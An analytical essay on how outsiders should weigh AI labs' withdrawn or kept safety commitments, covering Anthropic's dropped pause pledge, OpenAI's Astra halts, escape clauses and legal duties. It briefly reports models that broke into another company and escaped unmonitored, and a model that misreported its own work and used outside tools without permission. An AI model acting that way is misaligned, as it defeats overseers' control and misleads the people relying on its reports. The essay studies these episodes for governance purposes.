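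The two sides agree more about the original promise than about its withdrawal. Mowshowitz blamed Anthropic for making promises it was always going to break. Thomas, who supports the new policy, said staff had presented the old one as far more ironclad than it was. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault. Karnofsky wished the first version had not given that impression. A penalty for overpromising would answer much of Karnofsky's objection, because it would teach labs to promise carefully and leave them free to correct a mistake. It should be heaviest where a lab recruited staff or deflected criticism by citing the promise.

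### Making silence cost more than candour

A lab that wants to escape a promise can announce the change or quietly stop complying. If people punish open reversals too heavily, they encourage hidden ones.

Suppose a lab loses 10 points when it announces a reversal, on a scale that combines lost recruits, customers and goodwill, and outsiders catch 40 percent of silent breaches. If the lab loses 20 points when it is caught, a silent breach loses it 8 on average (40 percent of 20), so it does better to keep quiet. The two options are equal at a penalty of 25 points, so the penalty for a caught breach must be higher than that to make announcing the better choice.

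| Chance of catching a silent breach | What a caught breach must cost, if an open reversal costs 10 |
|---|---|
| 80% | More than 12.5 |
| 40% | More than 25 |
| 20% | More than 50 |
| 10% | More than 100 |

Outsiders can penalize a lab only so much. If the maximum penalty is 50 and they catch only one hidden breach in ten, hiding a breach carries an average penalty of 5, so the penalty for an open reversal has to be less than 5 for the lab to do better by being open. Observers who want to penalize open reversals more heavily therefore need to get better at finding hidden ones.

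But too lenient a penalty for open reversals can let a lab drop promises it should keep. If the penalty is 10, a lab that considers only its own losses will keep a promise when honouring it means a loss of 8, and drop one when it means a loss of 12. If dropping the second promise harms the people relying on it by 18, a penalty of 10 is too low. Raising it to 18 would make the lab keep the promise, but the penalty for a silent breach that is caught would then have to be more than 45.

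Labs that have secretly broken a promise will rarely confess if people penalize a confession as harshly as a discovered breach. Suppose the penalty for a discovered breach is 30, and the average penalty for staying silent is 12 because the breach may not be discovered. The penalty for confessing should be less than 12, so that the lab does better by confessing than by staying silent. It should also be more than the 10 the lab would have received for announcing the change in advance, so that labs still have a reason to be open from the start. A penalty of 11 meets both conditions.

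These penalties are the sum of what many people separately decide to do, and the lab can only guess at the total. An individual observer can still keep her own reactions in proportion. If a concealed breach has a 40 percent chance of being detected, she can react to it more than two and a half times as strongly as to an open one. The chance of detection varies with the promise. Anyone can compare two versions of a policy, as Zhu did, but perhaps only the lab's staff know whether it ran the tests it described.

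By this standard, Anthropic should lose less trust for dropping the pause than it would have for secretly ignoring it. The changes it left out of its account of the February rewrite deserve a heavier penalty relative to their importance, although many were minor and all were visible in the published text.

### Labs that promise nothing

A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's article was distressed that critics were harder on Anthropic for going back on its word than on OpenAI, which the reader accused of "laughing at the idea of safety." That description is unfair, since OpenAI has its own framework with a halting rule, but the complaint about incentives is sound. If people penalise only broken promises, the safest course for a lab is to make no promises.

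Suppose a promise earns a lab 3 points of goodwill, but the lab sees a 40 percent chance that it will have to announce a reversal and lose 10. The expected loss from reversal is 4 points, so the promise leaves the lab 1 point worse off on average. A cautious lab would stay silent, but if it lost 2 points of trust by staying silent, it would make the promise. Expected penalties can affect real policies. Karnofsky wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy had he expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable.

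Fewer ambitious promises might be an improvement if labs drop the ones they were never going to keep, since recruits and legislators would at least know what to expect. But before it fails, a promise can also lead a lab to do useful work, as the old policy did on jailbreaks, and that work is lost if the lab never makes the promise.

Observers should judge how safely a lab behaves separately from whether it keeps its word. A lab that never promised to pause can't have broken that promise, so an observer forecasting whether it would pause should give it no credit for that. The observer should usually rate it no more likely to pause than a comparable lab that made the promise and withdrew it. After February 2026, Anthropic was still committed to publishing regular Risk Reports. A lab that had never promised either a pause or a report had committed to less, and deserves criticism for that even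 though it has broken no promise.

### What each kind of observer can do

A regulator should treat one lab's dropping its commitment to pause as evidence about the whole industry, and stop counting on any voluntary pause when deciding how long a law can wait. Karnofsky observed that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do, so rules on testing, reporting and filters are the most likely to pass, while a duty to pause would need political support that voluntary practice has not created. A regulator can also do more than anyone else to expose hidden breaches, by protecting whistleblowers and requiring labs to list every material change to their policies. If that raised the chance of detection from 40 to 80 percent, it would halve the penalty needed to deter breaches.

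Employees are the most likely to notice when a lab breaks a promise without changing its wording. They have the most power to penalise a lab before they join, while it is still trying to recruit them. A candidate can ask the lab to state in writing which promises it would keep if a rival moved ahead. If current employees threaten to resign over an openly announced change, managers may learn to announce less, so it might be better to save that threat for cases of concealment.

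An investor who becomes less confident in Anthropic's promise to pause training should also become less confident in similar promises from every other lab she owns shares in. She has little incentive to punish the reversal, because a lab that won't stop training may earn her more. Others should therefore not expect shareholders to enforce safety promises against their own interests. She does have a reason to punish concealment, since a lab that hides a broken promise from the public may be hiding other things from her.

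Journalists influence how large the penalty is and which labs bear it. A lab that announces a reversal gets worse headlines than one that reverses silently, because reporters can work from its press release instead of spending days comparing documents. A newsroom could correct some of this by checking every lab's policy on a fixed schedule and by naming, in any story about a broken commitment, the competitors that never made that promise.

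A rival lab should consider it less likely that others will pause, but it also gains from exaggerating how much less Anthropic can be trusted. Its criticism is more convincing if it keeps the same promise itself. If it drops its own promise in response, outsiders should ask whether it faced the same pressure or just used Anthropic's reversal as a convenient precedent.

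## Judging which acts rebuild credibility

A penalty gives a lab a reason to keep its next promise, but it doesn't show that the lab has become more reliable. Before raising her forecast again, an observer who has lowered it should look for a *costly signal*, an act with a burden that only a steady lab will accept. Assurances don't qualify, because an opportunistic lab can issue them as easily as a steady one.

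### What an opportunist would refuse to pay

Suppose being believed is worth 50 to a steady lab, which expects to depend on people's trust for years, and 20 to an opportunistic lab, which expects to use that trust up soon. If an act requires either lab to sacrifice 30, the steady lab gains 20 overall and the opportunistic lab would lose 10, so only the steady lab does it. If the sacrifice is 10, both labs do it and observers can't tell them apart. If it is 60, neither does it. A convincing act therefore requires a sacrifice larger than what an opportunistic lab gains by being believed and smaller than what a steady lab gains.

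The same act can also cost a sincere lab less than an opportunistic one. A contract to pay a heavy fine for releasing an untested model costs very little for a lab that would never release one. An opportunistic lab that expects to be tempted would find the contract expensive, so signing it can be convincing even if nobody ever pays the fine.

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes four kinds of costly signal from the study of international conflict and applies them to AI.

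| Kind | When the lab pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it goes back on its word | Publicly promising to test every model |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to recover the money | Building a large testing facility |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, for as long as it keeps the commitment | Monitoring every training run |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn some back later | Designing models whose workings people can inspect |

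"Decoding Intentions" uses Anthropic as an example of installment costs, because the company held back its first chatbot, Claude, until a rival released a similar product.

A public promise constrains a lab only as much as the lab fears the outcry that would follow a reversal. Anthropic has been through one such outcry and kept growing, so a second pause commitment of the same kind would be less convincing than the first. Installment costs, which a lab takes on over time, are harder to fake for long, but outsiders have to be able to check that they continue.

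Some acts also look like bigger sacrifices than they are. After a public accident, even an opportunistic lab might stop training to calm its customers. Few acts perfectly distinguish opportunistic labs from others, so the observer has to estimate how many opportunistic labs would have done the same in that position.

### How many kept promises offset a broken one

In the main example, steady labs keep 85 percent of their costly promises and opportunistic labs keep 40 percent. Each kept promise multiplies the odds that a lab is steady by 85/40, or about 2.1, while a reversal divides them by 4. Two kept promises multiply the odds by about 4.5, which is slightly more than enough to undo one reversal.

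Promises that are easy to keep rebuild trust far more slowly. If steady labs keep 98 percent of them and opportunistic labs keep 95 percent, each kept promise multiplies the odds that a lab is steady by only about 1.03. A lab would have to keep 45 to undo the same reversal, which would take almost four years at one a month.

The number also depends on how the lab broke its word. The table uses the likelihood ratios estimated earlier for different kinds of reversal.

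| Reversal | Likelihood ratio | Costly promises needed | Cheap promises needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly excused by heavy pressure | 5/8 | 1 | 16 |
| Announced openly | 1/2 | 1 | 23 |
| Main example | 1/4 | 2 | 45 |
| Concealed, then discovered | 1/7 | 3 | 63 |

These figures assume that an opportunistic lab behaves no better after a reversal than before it, but a lab that knows people are watching has more reason to keep its promises. If opportunists kept 70 percent of the promises that required a sacrifice while they were being watched, each kept promise would multiply the odds by only 1.2, and the lab would need to keep eight instead of two. Promises that a lab keeps after public attention has moved on therefore deserve more weight.

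The breaking-point method is stricter still. If a lab that gave way at pressure 7 later keeps a promise at pressure 6, the observer can rely on it at 6 but has no new reason to think it would hold at 7. She can regain confidence in it at 7 only if the lab keeps a promise at that pressure or higher, or if something about the lab changes.

### What restored belief in low inflation

Paul Volcker took over the Federal Reserve in August 1979, when few people believed it would tolerate the unemployment needed to stop inflation. He tightened policy that October. But when a recession began in early 1980, the Fed let its main interest rate fall from above 17 percent in April to about 9 percent in July, and it soon had to tighten again. This time it persisted, and the rate reached nearly 20 percent. Unemployment rose to 10.8 percent in late 1982. Inflation fell from nearly 15 percent in the spring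 of 1980 to below 4 percent by the end of 1982.

An opportunistic central bank would almost certainly have stopped before one worker in ten was out of a job, so this was a very strong signal. Investors, who had already seen the Fed retreat once, in 1980, still took years to accept it. In mid-1984, with inflation at about 4 percent, they wanted more than 13 percent a year to lend to the American government for ten years. Large budget deficits explain some of that, but *Interest Rate Policy and the Inflation Scare Problem* (Goodfriend, 1993) interprets such jumps in long-term rates as a sign that investors feared inflation would return.

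The British government regained credibility much more easily. On May 6, 1997, days after winning an election, it gave the Bank of England control of interest rates and told it to meet an inflation target. Investors demand a higher return on ordinary bonds than on bonds that protect them against inflation, and the gap is a rough measure of the inflation they expect. After the announcement, the gap on long-term bonds fell by around half a percentage point. Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010), in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, found that investors' expectations of long-run inflation moved with economic news before 1997 and largely stopped doing so afterwards.

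Giving up control of interest rates was easy for ministers who never meant to cut them before an election, but less scrupulous ministers would have wanted to keep exactly that power. Nobody had to lose a job for the change, and Parliament could take the power back, but only in public.

A lab could do something similar by letting outsiders decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has gone that far. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals are already creating. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also keeps the final decision inside the company. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to stop its leaders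 from overruling the internal Safety Advisory Group.

### Paying part of what is owed

Governments that default on their debts can regain trust by paying some of what they owe. Cole, Dow and English (1995), in *Default, Settlement, and Signalling*, noted that since the 1820s defaulting countries had generally been able to borrow again once they settled with their old lenders. In their model, as in Phelan's, a government's type can change without anyone seeing it. A far-sighted government will pay part of the old debt because it values future loans, while a short-sighted one would rather keep the money. Lenders can therefore infer from the payment that the government has changed.

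Lenders also respond to how much they lost. *Sovereign Defaults* (Cruces and Trebesch, 2013) found that creditors lost an average of 37 percent in 180 debt restructurings between 1970 and 2010. Countries whose creditors lost 22 percentage points more typically paid about 1.5 points more in interest in the first year after the deal, and about 0.7 points more in the fourth and fifth years. They also waited longer before they could borrow again. Some of these countries may have imposed large losses because they were in worse trouble, which would have made lenders wary anyway.

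Anthropic could make amends by restoring some of the protection that people lost when it dropped the pause. The Future of Life Institute recommends that the company reverse the change entirely. Researchers at GovAI suggested smaller steps, such as committing a minimum staff or budget to its published safety goals, or requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. They recommended these partly because they would be easy for the company to adopt. But an opportunistic lab could adopt them easily too, so they would improve safety more than they would improve Anthropic's credibility.

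### Apologies and deception

Whether people forgive a broken promise may depend on whether they think they were lied to. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested this in *Promises and Lies*. Volunteers repeatedly chose whether to pass money to a partner. Any money they passed tripled, and the partner could return half of it or keep everything. The researchers controlled the partner's choices so that he behaved selfishly at first and then returned money every time.

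In one experiment, volunteers who had lost trust in a partner trusted him again after a run of good behaviour. But if he had also lied to them about what he would do, their trust never fully recovered, even when he apologised, promised to change and then behaved well. A promise to change sped up recovery, but it helped less after a lie. The experiment lasted only a few rounds, so "never" may be too strong for relationships that last for years.

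How quickly Anthropic can regain an observer's trust depends partly on what she thinks its staff believed in 2023. Keeping a few difficult promises should be enough if she thinks they sincerely regarded the policy as binding, but she should want many more if she thinks they knew it wasn't and said it was.

Apologies have limits even when nobody has lied. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had arrived late. Uber sent some of them an apology, some an apology with a coupon for a later trip, and some nothing, then tracked their spending. The coupon did far more than the apology to increase later spending. Customers who received apologies for several late rides could spend less than those who received none. Promising better service in an apology was also risky, because it raised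 the standard for the next ride.

Repeated apologies can also backfire for AI labs, though an abandoned safety commitment is far more serious than a late taxi. Holden Karnofsky and Drake Thomas both accepted that Anthropic had let people think the old policy was firmer than it was. Their admissions were candid and probably helped, but they required little sacrifice from the company. If Anthropic drops a second prominent commitment and explains itself just as candidly, people may take the explanation as a sign that more reversals will follow.

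### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI stopped or withheld work twice in 2026. On August 7 it said it would slow development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI was following an existing rule in its framework for models at the Critical threshold, which applied whether or not it planned to release them.

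According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its large training run on August 28, three weeks after announcing the halt, because its new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. On September 1 it rated Astra its first Critical model and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It launched the model that month.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no sum. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it had cut off research models that could run code or use tools with access to the internet, and reviewed each project before letting it resume. Some of the burden continues after the halt. Monitoring still uses computing power, and if it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm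 is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This continuing burden is an installment cost, and it is more convincing than two weeks without training as long as OpenAI keeps it up.

On August 18, with its largest run still on hold, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the models the company was building. An observer should be suspicious of a lab that rewrites its rules during a halt, because it could end the halt by lowering the standard. But OpenAI did not lower the Critical threshold to get Astra through. Two weeks after announcing the revision, it still applied the threshold and found that Astra had crossed it.

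The safeguards are a bigger concern. The framework had left OpenAI to specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the company wrote much of that standard during the halt and then decided for itself that it had met the standard. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests from people trying to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for an earlier model. OpenAI has further defences against the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse, but the framework did not include a minimum refusal rate that outsiders could use to judge this result.

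Many opportunistic labs would probably also have paused in OpenAI's position. OpenAI's models had just hacked another company, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had admitted that OpenAI underestimated the model that escaped and so had nobody monitoring it. The company was also preparing to go public, and several senior safety staff had left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

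Helen Toner, who co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for other labs. She had left OpenAI's board in 2023 after voting to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, so her praise is unlikely to come from loyalty.

OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the planned October launch of an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence. Zeff (2026) reported the decision on September 28 in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

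OpenAI's researchers had found these faults in internal tests, so the company could have released the model and said nothing. Four weeks earlier, it had written that safety would require "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient". It then slowed down when the protections of a nearly finished product fell short.

OpenAI still gave up less than it might seem by holding the model back. It had already spent the money on training, so it lost only the extra sales and prestige. It also had other new models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller GPT-6 models that same month, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Even a lab with no interest in safety would have had some reason to make the same decision, because a model that misleads people about its own work could have driven customers away.

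In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision to halt, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

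Suppose that roughly 90 percent of steady labs and 70 percent of opportunistic labs would have paused as OpenAI did in August, and that 80 and 40 percent would have withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra. The likelihood ratios are then about 1.3 for the pause and 2 for the withdrawal. An observer who was 37 percent sure that OpenAI was steady would become 60 percent sure, and her estimate of the chance that it keeps its next costly promise would rise from 57 to 67 percent. The real gain is probably smaller, because the same summer of accidents influenced both decisions, so they are not fully independent. Neither decision shows that OpenAI would stop for several months while a rival overtook it.

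### Anthropic's reports, goals and reviewers

Anthropic replaced its pause commitment mainly with promises to publish information. It must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risks, even if rivals' models are equally dangerous, so a report can be unfavourable. The company's main conclusion in August 2026, days before OpenAI announced its training pause, was favourable. According to Axios, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

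A lab's favourable report about itself is weak evidence, and can even count slightly against the lab. Suppose 30 percent of steady labs' reports contain findings that hurt the lab, compared with 5 percent of opportunistic labs' reports. A steady lab is then six times as likely to publish an unfavourable report, so seeing one would raise the observer's belief that Anthropic is steady from 37 to 78 percent. A favourable report would lower her belief to 30 percent, because opportunistic labs publish favourable reports somewhat more often (95 percent of the time, compared with 70). The drop would be smaller, or disappear, if steady labs are also safer and so have fewer damaging findings to report.

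The reports are also useful because they contain claims that people can check later. Anthropic has promised to keep its practices consistent with each report, or to track and report noteworthy departures. If a former employee or a security breach revealed that a described safeguard had never existed, observers would have clear evidence of a broken promise.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap has a similar weakness. Researchers at GovAI pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic reached one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, which may reflect hard work or an easy target. It could gain more credibility by admitting that it missed a goal and keeping that goal in place. Its policy requires each Risk Report to discuss missed goals and changes to the Roadmap, and the company has promised to keep old versions online, so observers can check whether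 a difficult goal has disappeared without explanation.

Outside reviewers can make a favourable report more convincing, since an opportunistic lab would have more to fear from them. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised some of the reasoning. Anthropic's current policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers receive nearly the whole report, have 30 days to comment, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

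Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, Anthropic must arrange one only if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had reached this threshold, so its next Risk Report could be the first real test of the rule. But the rule refers to a model that crosses the threshold, and the company had said that its newest released model did not do so by itself. The observer should lower her forecast if the company relied on that difference to avoid a review, because it would be reinterpreting the commitment, and raise it if the company invited reviewers without being clearly obliged to.

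In November 2026, OpenAI announced a comparable pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. These assessors could verify that OpenAI is still paying for the monitoring it introduced in August, which outsiders can't see. The arrangement will be most convincing if an assessor publishes a finding that embarrasses OpenAI and the company continues the programme.

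The training delay that Anthropic announced on November 30 may be its strongest step toward rebuilding trust since February, because it is longer than OpenAI's main stoppage and no accident prompted it. If half of steady labs and a quarter of opportunistic labs would do the same, completing the delay would raise an observer's belief that Anthropic is steady from 37 to 54 percent. She should wait until January to make the full update, and then look at what Anthropic improved before it resumed. Because the company chose both the length of the delay and the test for ending it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it waited until its safeguards were ready or just until the date it had picked.

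### What the law adds

A lab can also make a promise more believable by accepting a legal penalty for breaking it. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to follow their published frameworks. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how the company manages them, and whether it follows its framework, with an exception for honest mistakes. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

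New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, including the duty to publish and justify material changes. Companies must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, where California generally allows 15 days. A repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

Both laws let a lab weaken its framework as long as it explains the change publicly. They would have done little to stop what Anthropic did in February 2026, when it published a new policy and gave its reasons. They do much more against a lab that secretly breaks a published promise or quietly changes the text. The maximum fines are very small for companies this large. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which California's law begins to apply, and far less than a lab would lose by pausing. An investigation by the attorney general might worry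 a lab more, because it could expose internal documents.

These duties probably do not cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework and meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It wants the policy to focus on the most severe risks, and it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, not the legal one. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties separately from the Preparedness Framework, which goes beyond the law in places.

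A good argument for this separation is that if every voluntary promise became legally binding, lawyers would make sure that labs promised as little as possible. But as a result, courts may not enforce the promises people rely on most, such as the remaining commitments in Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's rule about halting development. An observer can check whether each promise also appears in the lab's compliance framework. If it does, the lab risks a fine for breaking it. If it appears only in the voluntary policy, the lab's main reason to keep it is still its reputation, though the ban on misleading statements could apply if the lab lied about what it was doing.

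A lab also earns less credit for publishing information that the law already requires it to prepare. GovAI's researchers noted that Anthropic's Risk Reports appear to contain broadly the same information that California and the European Union already expect labs to give regulators. Even an opportunistic lab has to prepare much of that material. Anthropic still deserves credit for making it public and for including anything the law does not require.

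A lab could strengthen a promise by moving it from its voluntary policy into its compliance framework. A steady lab would lose little beyond legal fees, because it expects to comply anyway, while an opportunist would lose the option of quietly breaking the promise. Either could still withdraw the promise in public and explain why.

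## Writing commitments that say when they will give way

Nobody outside Anthropic knew how much pressure would make the company drop its pause commitment, and its staff may not have known either. A lab can reduce that uncertainty with an escape clause that states exactly when it may suspend a promise, so that outsiders can tell a permitted suspension from a broken promise. Economists began to model such clauses in the late 1980s, though governments had relied on them for much longer.

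### Why an exception needs a price

In 1989 the economists Robert Flood and Peter Isard considered a central bank whose simple rule works well in most years and badly in a few. Following the rule rigidly does damage in a crisis, but deciding freely every year brings back the problem of time inconsistency. Flood and Isard showed that the bank can do better than either by following the rule in normal times and overriding it after a large shock. But the policymaker has to face a penalty for overriding the rule, or he will do it every year.

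Suppose surprise inflation is worth 2 to a policymaker in an ordinary year and 10 in a year with a severe shock, which happens one year in ten. If there is no penalty for overriding a zero-inflation rule, he always overrides it. If the penalty is 50, he never does, even when the economy badly needs it. If the penalty is 5, he overrides the rule only when a severe shock hits. If he creates 8 percent inflation each time, the public expects 0.8 percent on average, compared with 8 percent when there is no penalty.

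In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can still overrule him, but doing so carries a penalty. In ordinary years, overruling him isn't worth the penalty. After a severe shock, the banker foresees that the government would overrule him and gives it just enough of what it wants to prevent that. The government never uses its power, but having it changes policy in bad years. A lab's safety staff could similarly soften a standard just enough that executives never need to suspend it. Outsiders would see that the suspension clause had never been used and might not notice that the standard had weakened.

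Maurice Obstfeld warned in 1997 that an escape clause can cause the crisis it is meant for. Suppose a government has fixed its exchange rate but may devalue in an emergency, which would do it 10 units of political damage. If workers and investors expect the rate to hold, holding it does only 6 units of damage, so the government holds it. If they expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages and interest rates to protect themselves. Unemployment rises, holding the rate now does 14 units of damage, and the government devalues, even though only expectations have changed. Raising the damage from devaluing to 15 units would prevent this, but it would also keep the government from devaluing in a real slump in which holding the rate did 14 units of damage.

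If two labs each promise to pause unless the other races, both could end up racing. If each expects the other to use this exception, each will train its next model as a precaution, which will give the other grounds to use it.

### The gold standard and its return at the old price

Under the gold standard, a country promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price. Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland argued in 1995 that this was a rule with an exception everyone understood. In a major war, a government could suspend the exchange and print money to pay its soldiers, provided that it later resumed at the old price. Britain suspended the exchange in 1797, during its war with revolutionary France, and fully resumed at the prewar price in 1821. The United States suspended it early in the Civil War and resumed in 1879, also at the prewar price.

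War was a good trigger because anyone could see it, and few governments would start one just to print money. Returning to gold at the old price made the suspension much less like a default. At its lowest point in 1864, a paper dollar bought less than 40 cents' worth of gold, but anyone who kept it until 1879 could exchange it for a full gold dollar. Bordo and Kydland thought this record helped governments borrow in the next emergency, because lenders expected to be repaid in money of the old value.

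Returning to gold at the old price could badly hurt an economy. Britain did so in 1925, although its wages and prices had risen too far for many exporters to compete, and it had years of high unemployment before leaving in 1931. France returned in the same decade with the franc at about a fifth of its old value. Several poorer countries suspended convertibility repeatedly or never returned at the old price, so the exception preserved trust mainly where governments were willing to accept the economic harm of returning.

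An exception can also calm people. A related British law limited how many banknotes the Bank of England could issue without gold to back them. In the panic of 1847, the government allowed the Bank to exceed the limit as long as it charged at least 8 percent on its loans. The announcement ended the panic, and the Bank didn't need to issue the extra notes. People had been hoarding notes because they feared a shortage, and the exception removed that fear. Obstfeld's investors, by contrast, feared the exception. Labs are more like those investors, because each lab mainly fears that a rival will stop waiting.

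### The Bank of England's 7 percent threshold

In August 2013, under its new governor Mark Carney, the Bank of England said it would not raise its interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment fell to 7 percent. Unemployment was then 7.8 percent, and the Bank did not expect it to reach the threshold for about three years. Three "knockouts" would cancel the promise early:

- The Bank's rate-setting committee thought inflation was more likely than not to be at least 2.5 percent in 18 to 24 months' time.
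- People's expectations of medium-term inflation were no longer under control.
- A separate committee judged that low rates threatened financial stability in a way that other measures could not contain.

Britain's statistics office published the unemployment figure, so the Bank could not adjust it. The knockouts depended much more on the Bank's own judgement, but it never invoked any of them. The Bank's forecast was wrong, because unemployment fell below the threshold within months and the Bank had expected that to take years. Figures published in January 2014 showed unemployment at 7.1 percent. In February the Bank replaced the threshold with vaguer guidance about spare capacity in the economy, and figures published in April showed unemployment at 6.9 percent.

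The Bank kept its literal promise. It had said only that it would reconsider interest rates once unemployment fell to 7 percent, and it didn't raise them until November 2017. But many people had taken this as a forecast of when rates would rise. After Carney hinted in June 2014 that a rise might come sooner than markets expected, the MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend". The Bank had chosen unemployment as a sign of how close the economy was to overheating, but firms then hired far more people than it had expected without wages rising much. A lab that ties a promise to one test score runs the same risk, because the score can pass the threshold long before or long after the danger it is meant to indicate appears.

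### What labs have written so far

Theory and history suggest five questions to ask about any such clause. Can outsiders observe the condition that triggers it? Does someone other than the lab decide whether that condition holds? Must the lab do anything when it invokes the clause? Does the lab lose anything by invoking it? Is there a way to restore the original promise?

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in Fortune). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was among the first to criticise this wording. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

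OpenAI may use the provision only if overall risk does not increase, as The Decoder noted. That condition becomes easier to meet as the rival behaves worse. If a competitor has already made a dangerous capability widely available, OpenAI can argue that a second such model adds little risk. The provision also lacks an end date, so OpenAI wouldn't have to restore its safeguards if the rival later improved. OpenAI could add one when it rewrites the framework.

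Anthropic's older policy had an escape clause in case rivals were reckless. Appendix A of the current policy contains *competitor-contingent commitments*, which bind the company only when its rivals meet some condition, usually that they are taking the same care. In the first of three scenarios, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

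In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then match their precautions, and delay if it has to. In the third, a competitor has a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's own and that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to copy it, but not necessarily a delay.

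Appendix A leaves Anthropic free until someone shows that a duty applies, whereas an ordinary escape clause keeps a lab bound until someone shows that an exception applies. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell. The second scenario is especially hard to establish because it requires evidence about every competitor. With five competitors and an independent 70 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, Anthropic would have only a 17 percent chance of getting it about all five. One careless competitor is also enough to cancel the duty, even though people most wanted the old pause commitment to hold when several labs were at the frontier and one of them was careless.

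If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to risks that other developers already create, it accepts a duty to publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the appendix was meant to signal intentions and that its upsides and downsides were both "pretty low".

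### Conditional support for a joint pause

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build tools "to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found growing agreement among the labs that they might soon need to slow down and that none could risk doing so alone.

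The Future of Life Institute examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had said about pausing. It found that a pause would begin only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop simultaneously on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals did not define what would start the pause, what would end it or who would judge. A lab can hold this position sincerely and still never pause, because a refusal by any one company would release all the others.

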